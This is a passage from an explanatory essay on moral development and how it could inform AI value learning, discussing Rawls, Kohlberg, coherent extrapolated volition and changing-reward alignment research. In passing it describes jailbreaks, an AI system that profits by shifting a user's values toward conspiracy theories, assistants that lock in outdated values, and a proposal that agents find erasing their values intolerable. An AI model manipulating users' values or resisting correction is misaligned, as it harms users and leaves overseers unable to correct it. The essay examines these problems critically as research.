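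The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a more careful way to choose whom to trust. His 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* describes a competent moral judge as someone who

- has at least normal intelligence;
- knows what an average person knows about the world, and the facts of the case;
- is reasonable, which includes listening to arguments and allowing for their own biases;
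- can imagine other people's interests and weigh them as carefully as their own.

Rawls selected competent judges for traits that help people find things out in any field, plus the sympathy that a fair decision requires. He did not require them to reach particular conclusions, because he wanted to find moral principles by studying their judgments, and choosing people who already accepted those principles would have made his argument circular. His criteria provide the strongest case for trusting maturity, since many adults have the knowledge they require and most six-year-olds lack it.

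But the same case gives graduates no special authority. Rawls thought that a person of normal intelligence could have as much moral insight as a brilliant one, so the Kipsigis men whose neighbours asked them to settle disputes might well qualify without much schooling. He also considered it a mark of ideology to claim that one race, class or institution has a monopoly on truth and justice. Trusting people because they had been to university would come close to making that claim.

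Nor did Rawls trust everything that competent judges say. He counted only their considered judgments, which had to meet seven conditions:

- The judge does not risk punishment for the decision.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it.
- The conflict of interests is real, not hypothetical.
- The judge has looked into the facts and heard all sides.
- The judge feels certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
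- The judge does not reach the decision by consciously applying ethical principles.

The Heinz dilemma, the runaway tram and the sinking boats would all fail because they are invented. The hard kidney choices would fail on two counts, because the patients were hypothetical and people decided inconsistently. Judgments from an annotator who worked from a developer's list of principles would fail the last condition.

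Rawls also called the actual causes of people's judgments irrelevant to his method, but he did not ignore them entirely. If a well-tested principle conflicts with a considered judgment, people may decide that the judgment was wrong. Rawls hoped they would then find a cause, such as a factual mistake or a narrow bias, that explained why they had been so sure. His method therefore uses a judgment's origin to explain an error that people have already found on other grounds.

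Adults can know more than children and still make worse moral judgments. When two people were in danger, American adults tended to save the more intelligent one, while American children showed no reliable preference. Developers who automatically trusted adults over children would have to treat the adults' preference as a moral improvement. Rawls could avoid that conclusion because nobody had checked whether those adults met his standards.

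### Trusting early judgments

The opposite rule is to trust what people think before custom and self-interest influence them. Thomas Reid, whom Kahane quotes, thought that we should be more confident in beliefs we form "before we could reason, and before we could learn it by instruction". The developmental evidence gives this idea some support. Children in several societies start to resemble local adults only in middle childhood, so younger children's judgments may reflect less local custom. A five-year-old also has no career or farm to protect, and so may not share a belief that adults hold because it is convenient.

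Reid's further reason was that God had designed human nature to lead us to the truth. Without it, his rule may just replace custom with another unexamined cause, natural selection, which favours whatever helps creatures survive and reproduce. Kahane doubts that natural selection tracks moral truth. He also doubts that philosophers can use evolution against only the intuitions they dislike. The philosopher Joshua Greene has suggested that we may feel little for distant children in need because our ancestors could never have met them, and that this makes our neglect hard to defend. Kahane replies that evolution also explains why we think we should help anybody at all, so the same argument could just as well lead us to help nobody.

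It is not clear how much such arguments depend on the empirical details. Kahane holds that they require only that some evolutionary explanation is likely, no matter which, while Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, holds that the details matter. They certainly matter for a rule about early judgments, because even an early judgment may have been taught. Picture books, for instance, may shape what young children think of animals. Young children also have interests of their own, which show when they divide stickers.

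The moral judgments of Kohlberg's young son are both a strong argument for trusting early judgments and a counterexample. At four, he refused to eat meat because it is bad to kill animals, and he kept this up for six months while his parents argued against it. Then his father read him a book in which Inuit hunters killed a seal. The boy said there was one kind of meat he would eat, and it was the hunters. Kohlberg saw two early values at work, concern for life and a belief in paying people back. Anyone who trusted the boy's judgments because they were early would have to accept both. To keep the mercy and discard the revenge, we would have to justify the choice by some standard other than how early the values appeared.

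### The adult ranking of humans over animals

The two rules give opposite answers about the sinking boats, where adults favour people over dogs far more strongly than children do. A rule that trusts maturity sides with the adults and a rule that trusts early judgments sides with the children, but neither considers why people change. The possible reasons have very different implications:

| Why adults favour people more | What this would imply |
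|---|---|
| They have learned a relevant fact, such as how many others a person's death affects | It supports the adult ranking |
| They see more clearly that saving one means losing the other | It supports the adult ranking if children had missed this |
| They have adopted the custom around them | It supports neither ranking until we know why the custom exists |
| They eat animals and want to feel justified | It counts against the adult ranking |

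The evidence does not clearly favor any one of these explanations, though neither better knowledge of animals' feelings nor a better grasp of the trade-off seems to explain much. Custom remains plausible, but it could explain the children's answers too.

Some evidence suggests that self-interest plays a part. Marshall and colleagues describe an experiment in which children were more likely than adults to think it wrong to harm animals for food. When the researchers described an animal as intelligent, adults were more likely than children to ignore this if it belonged to a species that people usually eat. If people disregard a relevant fact precisely when it is inconvenient, their judgment is probably unreliable. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because American adults do not eat dogs and still strongly favour people over them.

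Kohlberg's theory doesn't settle the matter either. One of his participants, Tommy, said at 13 that a person can get along without a pet, and at 16 that nobody becomes as attached to a dog as to a human being. Kohlberg thought these reasons were immature, because they would give no value to a woman whose husband did not love her. At 24, Richard said that human life takes precedence over any other moral or legal value, and Kohlberg placed him at Stage 6. This principle protects every human being, but it assumes without argument that humans come first. Kohlberg asked his audience why people may kill and eat animals but not each other, wondered how many had a good answer, and gave none himself. Rawls's competent judges would not settle the matter, because he required them to understand only *human* interests.

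How strongly adults favor people over dogs also matters. Suppose a life is worth more if it has longer to run, and the person would live another 50 years and each dog another ten. That would justify saving one person over one dog, but if the years added up, six dogs would outweigh the person. The grief of family and friends might raise that number, but saving one person over 100 dogs needs a much stronger reason than saving one person over one dog. We therefore have better grounds for accepting the adults' choice when it involves one dog than when it involves 100. Researchers could learn more by telling children about the person's family and plans. If the children then chose as adults do, that would suggest adults are responding to something relevant.

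### Why a stable judgment can be wrong

If adults and children had agreed about the dogs, it would have been just as uncertain whether they were right, but hardly anyone would have asked. People of different ages do largely agree in favouring their own group. Young American children thought people had more of a duty to help members of their own group, even when the groups differed only in name and shirt colour. Marshall and colleagues report that adults across cultures consistently care most about family and friends and less about outsiders.

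Some of this favouritism may be justified, because parents have responsibilities to their own children that they don't have to other people's. But a stranger's shirt has nothing to do with how badly she needs help, and a preference based on it would be no better justified if every child and adult shared it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, explained why agreement can be weak evidence. If evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all have it is no reason to think it is justified. For example, if there is a 95% chance that people would favour their own group whether or not this is right, finding that they do doesn't change the odds that it is right. Agreement is evidence for a view only if people would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false.

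Selection can produce agreement too. Most philosophers reject the idea that pleasure is all that matters, partly because of a thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find this example unconvincing, and that few of those students become philosophers. The consensus may therefore exist partly because people who would have disagreed didn't enter the field. Agreement among annotators could arise in a similar way if developers keep the ones who agree with one another.

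Rawls gave stability a more modest role. He refused to rely on a judgment if competent people disagreed about it, but their agreement was only one of his seven conditions. An example from Charles Darwin suggests how little agreement might prove. Darwin wrote that if human beings had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Researchers in that world could test women of every age in every society, repeat the question a week later, and find that this judgment was highly stable.

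## How value learning could use the developmental evidence

Developmental evidence describes what people judge to be right, not what is right, so it could not show Darwin's bee-like humans that they were wrong. It can still inform more limited decisions about what a system should assume before it has any data, in what order it should learn, whether it should aim at what people want now or what they would want later, and how quickly it should update.

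### An inherited core as a starting guess

A system that infers values from behaviour has to begin with a guess about them. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) propose basing the guess on what people share with other mammals. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

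A better starting guess should let a system learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that has information about a dog's nutritional value but not about the family's love for it. Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities that the dog is a companion or food, and that each observation, such as a child stroking the dog, is three times as likely if the dog is a companion. It would need five observations to reach a 99% probability that the dog is a companion. If it started with a 95% probability that people care for the animals they live with, it would need only two. But if the animal was livestock and the evidence pointed that way just as strongly, the same starting assumption would raise the number needed from five to seven.

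Sarma and Hay also hope that a shared core could help to resolve disputes. If one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may just want something spicy and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures could be like this. Some surely are, but Ana, who picked more apples, and Ben, who missed lunch, both want more of the same six sweets, and one can get more only if the other gets less.

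Later accounts try to specify what is inborn. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute divides the brain into a Steering Subsystem, which works as genes specify, and a Learning Subsystem, which starts out random and learns within a lifetime. He places a set of inborn social reactions in the Steering Subsystem and argues that they give rise to compassion, friendship and the sense of justice, but also to spite. In the comments on evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller's essay *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes guesses that describing the brain's inborn rewards might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, while describing everything one adult wants might take millions or billions. If that is roughly right, genes might give people a liking for approval, but they could hardly specify a rule about widows and fish.

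The inborn part may not be kind, either. *Social drives 2* gives an example in which Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to pick one. Because Beth's lobbying threatens Alice's evening, Alice's brain moves Beth from friend towards enemy on an inborn scale. If this goes far enough, Alice stops finding Beth's happiness rewarding and starts to enjoy her misfortune. An AI system that copied the whole inborn part would copy that reaction along with the sympathy.

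Researchers also can't find the inborn part just by looking for what appears early. Byrnes points out that sex drive increases at puberty, and that a person with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas may not show it until she encounters those ideas as an adult. Conversely, Miller describes an argument by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that genes can leave a lot for children to learn from their surroundings, as long as every child will encounter the same things, such as falling objects. A judgment could therefore appear early in every child and still be partly learned.

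Heritability estimates measure how much genetic differences explain differences between people, so they don't identify a shared core. Genes give nearly everyone two legs, but the heritability of leg number is low because most people with one leg lost the other through accident or illness.

Even a core of values that everyone accepted might be too general to settle a dispute. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, arrive at a core differently, by proposing five values without which humanity could not continue: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They concede that developers would need to specify such abstract values further before using them to judge a chatbot's answers. For example, nobody could work out from "survival" and "education" whether parents should take a 14-year-old out of school to help on the farm during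 a drought.

A core would therefore be more useful as a starting guess, or as a warning that something has gone wrong, than as a way to decide hard cases. Developers would also have to check which guesses the data can correct. The robot would eventually learn what the dog is for by observing. But if a system assumed that a judgment came from a shared human core when it came from school, further answers from schooled adults would never correct that mistake, as the promise-keeping example showed.

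### Teaching values in stages

Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of text, then teach it how to behave. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already knows far more than that adult would. Minai thinks this approach produces only a thin layer of good behaviour, which people can get past with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions.

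Minai proposes teaching artificial agents values in stages, the way people learn them. An agent would start with simple perceptions and actions and the values that go with them. As its abilities grew, it would learn more complex values, while the early ones continued to limit its choices. Minai suggests that a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and notes that owners house-train a dog before its behaviour becomes too complex. The goal is "bounded alignment", which means almost everyone the agent affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time.

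*Formal Raising* (2026) describes model raising, a related plan for language models from Aydin and colleagues. They would reorganise the training text to read like one individual's continuing experience, include dealings with other people and present lessons in a suitable order. *Formal Raising* points out that the plan does not settle how anyone could check which values the model had learned.

The best evidence that human stages might carry over to machines concerns language, not values. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), children's brains represent the sounds of speech before they represent words and concepts, and language models seem to go through a similar sequence in training. The review suggests that the structure of language may push any learner through this order. It also cites research in which models wrote more complex language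 when asked to play older children, with a spurt between the ages of one and two. This evidence is much weaker, because the models were playing roles and were not developing as they answered.

Moral learning may have some fixed order too. A learner probably has to distinguish what people meant to do from what happened before it can excuse an accident. But much of the order in childhood has causes that a model lacks. If four-year-olds blame Jack for the broken mirror because they can't hold back their first reaction, a model without that weakness doesn't need to go through the same stage, and training it to blame people for accidents would teach it a mistake. A model also lacks the memories of pain that Turiel's account relies on and the childhood friendships among equals that Piaget's relies on. Minai's own list of differences between people and future artificial agents adds to the doubt,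 because such agents may have no family and no childhood illnesses or injuries, and may be able to copy and alter their own minds.

Kohlberg's stages would also make a poor curriculum for training models. Kasat and colleagues use the spread of human answers across the stages only as a baseline for spotting unusual patterns in models, not as a standard of moral truth. Human adults give roughly half their answers at Stage 4, but training a model to do the same would not improve it.

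Minai's article is a position paper and reports no experiments. A fair test would train copies of a small model on the same material, one in stages and one in random order, then compare how easily jailbreaks or further training overcame their values. A third copy could learn each idea after the ideas it depends on, regardless of children's ages. If it did as well as the staged copy, developers would not need to imitate childhood.

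Minai wants agents to accept correction, but also to hold their values so deeply that they would find erasing them intolerable. If this succeeded, an agent would presumably resist losing a bad value as firmly as a good one, making bad values harder to correct.

### Growing up farther together

Teaching an AI system the way we teach a child usually means teaching it what adults value now. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming a very powerful AI at what humanity would want after growing up further. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for would not give him what he wants.

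*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends this from one fact about boxes to everything that might change people's minds. The AI would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the predicted wishes that agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly has the AI act to whatever extent most existing people would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagreed about much else.

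This proposal is attractive because it does not preserve the moral mistakes of one period. Yudkowsky notes that people who are not very old can remember when Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he wonders which of today's ordinary practices will look as bad. A fixed list of principles could make such practices permanent. He also tries to limit how far the AI relies on its own predictions. The AI should consider how unpredictable a person's future wish is (he calls this spread), whether the wish contradicts itself (muddle) and how hard it would be to explain to the person today (distance). Where humanity's future course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open.

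Yudkowsky uses "grown up farther together" to mean that the AI should predict how people would develop while influencing one another, rather than how each would develop alone. He wants the prediction to include the influences that make people nicer.

As they get older, children in Germany and Uganda increasingly differ on whether strangers have to help, and children also come to follow their own community's norms about sharing. Growing up farther can therefore increase disagreement. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he imagines people who had "grown up farther together", and these children grew up in separate societies. If a German and a Ugandan child had grown up in the same town, they might well have agreed, but what they agreed on would probably have depended on the town.

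An AI that predicted how people would grow together would have to decide who talks to whom in the prediction, how often, and how much prestige each person has. In the experiments on sharing, a short video of one adult made children more or less generous. If the AI's prediction included influence of that kind, people might come to agree through conformity, without learning anything relevant to the question. Yudkowsky suggests that the prediction could leave out influences that people would not want to count, but people from different societies may disagree about which those are. He accepts, with the words "okay. Whatever," that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final results, each best by its own standard.

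A participant in the online discussion *CEV* argues that the phrase only hides the difficulty. In the participant's view, people's ideals differ more than the choices they make within the limits of real life, so agreement gets harder to find the further an AI extrapolates. The participant would first work out what humanity wants collectively, then extrapolate it.

Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old has no idea in its mind that it should become an adult. That idea comes from genes and parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might never arrive at a normal person. He considers the possibility that humanity will require a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding where to go from there. Someone would still have to decide which changes count as growth. An American six-year-old who would save two dogs over one person will probably favour the person by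 the time she is 20, and it is unclear whether she will have learned something relevant or just adopted a custom.

Small extrapolations are more useful. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and researchers can at least test extrapolations of that size. They could give people in several societies the same facts about a case, have some discuss it with people from their own society and others in mixed groups, then ask everyone again in private a month later. If both kinds of group moved to the same answer and kept it, that would suggest they had learned something. If people agreed only in the mixed groups and changed back once they were home, conformity would explain it better.

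### Whose standard counts when values change

Developers could let a system follow people's values as they change, rather than predict where those values are heading. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is difficult. Reinforcement learning usually treats a decision problem as a series of situations in which a system chooses actions and collects reward by one fixed standard. In the paper's version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, the person's standard can change at every step, and the system's actions can change it.

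Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates his first exposure to one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three exposures, so it will convert him. A system that keeps using Bob's original standard will leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned his values, it will keep pulling him back to conspiracy theories even after he has changed his mind. This is value lock-in, in which systems fix people's present values by continuing to act on them and reinforce them. Retraining the system may not help, because by then Bob may ask for more conspiracy theories.

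Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the standard and find faults in all of them. Six are especially relevant here:

| Standard for judging the system's actions | Attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The person lives through that moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| The person's values at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | The system may have manipulated those values |
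| The person's values at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | Early values can become locked in |
| The values the person would have had without the AI | Natural change can continue | The AI cannot aim to help people improve on them |
| One privileged set, such as coherent extrapolated volition | It works if the set is right | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set of values the person could have | No set rates the result as worse than having no AI | The system may have to do nothing |

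A homework assistant that a girl used from age 6 to 16 would face most of these problems. If it served the values she had at 6, it would discourage her from growing out of them. If it aimed for high ratings from moment to moment, it could get them by teaching her to be satisfied with easy work. If it served her values at 16, it could change her in any way she would approve of afterwards. A rule against all influence would not solve these problems, because influencing children is part of a teacher's job.

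*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between preference changes that come from learning and those that don't. If a woman no longer wants to book a hotel because she has learned that it is infested with bedbugs, her new preference is better informed, so an assistant can serve it. But if she takes up a new way of life, or gets used to circumstances that leave her few choices, her new preferences aren't better informed than her old ones, so the assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

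Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A good assistant stays uncertain about what a person values and does not assume that a preference in one situation applies in another. It also accepts that some choices have no clearly best option, and helps the person make an informed decision. They argue that annotation often works this way already, because developers ask annotators whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what they would personally like. But Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to go by their own preferences.

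The approach still needs people to agree about what makes a good assistant. Parents and teenagers may disagree about whether it should keep the teenagers' secrets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms. For a chatbot that children use, children should be part of that negotiation.

### How quickly to follow changing values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use mathematics and simulations to study what happens when everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and updates it at every step:

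new model = (1 − λ) × old model + λ × current values

The learning rate λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1, the new model is 90% old model and 10% current values.

Suppose a user's values move steadily in one direction by 0.02 a step, on a scale from −1 to 1. At each step, the model makes up a tenth of the gap and the user moves another 0.02 away. A gap that starts at zero grows to 0.02, then 0.038, then about 0.054, and reaches 0.13 after ten steps. It stops growing when the distance the model makes up equals the distance the user moves:

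0.1 × gap = 0.02, so gap = 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2

From then on, the model moves as fast as the user but stays 0.2 behind. The lag equals the drift per step divided by λ. Tomašev and colleagues' simulations use a slower default drift of 0.002, which would leave the model 0.02 behind if the drift were steady.

An outdated model does more damage if the assistant influences its user. In the simulations, each assistant pulls its user towards its model, while users try to adapt their values to changing circumstances. When circumstances change by 0.02 a step and all other settings are at their defaults, the formula for a single user gives a lag behind circumstances of 0.4 without this pull and 0.8 with it. The user may not notice, because people in the simulations trust an assistant whose model matches their own values, and the two can match closely when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call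 this a trust trap.

Lock-in can also slow a whole society if its institutions respond to what people value. If institutions adjust to public opinion as quickly as individuals adjust to circumstances, society would change at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, according to another of Tomašev and colleagues' formulas. With the default assistants, it would change at a third of that speed.

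These results depend on the assumption that, at any time, some set of values best suits society's circumstances, and that people do better the closer their values are to it. Under this assumption, a pull towards past values can only hurt when circumstances keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims, and acknowledge that people may sometimes have a moral duty to resist social change. For example, if a society were becoming more tolerant of cruelty, an assistant that held its users back from that change would do some good.

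Raising λ reduces the lag but makes the model follow random measurement errors more closely. The table uses the update rule to calculate both effects. The last column covers the case where a person's values stay the same but each measurement of them includes a random error. It compares the model's typical error with the typical error in one measurement.

| λ | Lag if values drift by 0.02 a step | Random error that remains |
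|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 100% |

People went against their usual choice about one time in seven on the hard kidney questions, so an AI that updates quickly would often treat wavering as a change of values. If people really had changed their minds, an AI that updates slowly would treat the change as wavering. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone may not show which has happened.

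Developers don't have to use the same λ for every value. They could set it low for judgments that are stable across ages and societies, such as the judgment that it is wrong to hurt an innocent person for one's own convenience, and higher for customs, such as how to address a teacher. A run of cruel training examples would then have little effect on the judgment about harm. But if a judgment with a low λ turned out to be mistaken, the system would be slow to correct it.

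A fast learner may also mistake its own influence on users for their values. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with an opinionated language model. They also cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Many people would welcome the second change but not the first, and the update rule would treat both the same way.

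Carroll and colleagues define an AI system's influence on a person's values by comparison with how those values would have developed without the system. Researchers could estimate that influence by randomly assigning some people to go without the system for a while. Children who have grown up without AI will become harder to find, which is a good reason to record their judgments soon.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant could weaken its pull and raise λ whenever its user fell behind changing circumstances. In their simulations, this helps users adapt after a sudden shock. But the assistant would have to know which values suited the new circumstances, and if developers could tell it that, they would have much less need for it to learn values from people. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that rapid adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

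### Tests that developers could run

Developers can measure how much moral judgments vary without first deciding which of these approaches is best. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that values differ between generations and stages of life, and that the conditions people grow up in shape their later values. Adolescents, for example, are especially sensitive to rewards and peer influence. Answers also depend on how questions are worded, ordered and formatted, so Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking about a preference can help create it. A useful test therefore has to vary both the people who answer and the way researchers ask the questions.

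Developers could vary who answers by putting the same moral questions to four groups in each of five societies: children aged 6 to 8, children aged 10 to 12, adults who left school early, and graduates. With 100 people in each of these 20 groups, they would need 2,000 participants, fewer than Zhang and colleagues hired. The percentage of each group giving a particular answer would have a margin of error of about ten points, small enough to reveal the large differences that matter most. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 400 people per group.

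Developers could use children's answers mainly to find out which adult judgments develop late or differ with schooling, and then look into why. School-entry dates would help separate the effects of schooling from those of wealth. The children's answers need not count as votes on how a chatbot should behave.

Asking each person the same question twice would help distinguish disagreement between people from indecision. Suppose a group splits 60–40 between two answers. If everyone is undecided and chooses the more popular answer 60% of the time, a person's two answers will match about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of people always choose one answer and 40% always choose the other, each person's two answers will always match. Researchers could then give people relevant facts and time to think, and ask a third time to see whether their answers change.

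Developers would then have to keep this information instead of averaging it away. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, two communities need opposite values, +1 and −1, but strong social influence pulls both to 0, which suits neither. A reward model that pools their answers produces the same poor result immediately. It could instead produce a separate score for each community, or a range that widens when people disagree or waver. If a user asked whether she had to help a stranger, a chatbot could say that helping would be good but that people disagree about whether it is a duty.

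To check whether the ranges are wide enough, developers could train a reward model on every group but one and have it predict the remaining group's answers. If a model trained only on graduates' answers predicted early school leavers' answers well on lying but badly on family duties, it should report more uncertainty about family duties. But before a chatbot tells users that people disagree about a moral question, developers need to check that the disagreement is real, because some children may have answered differently only because they lost track of the story.
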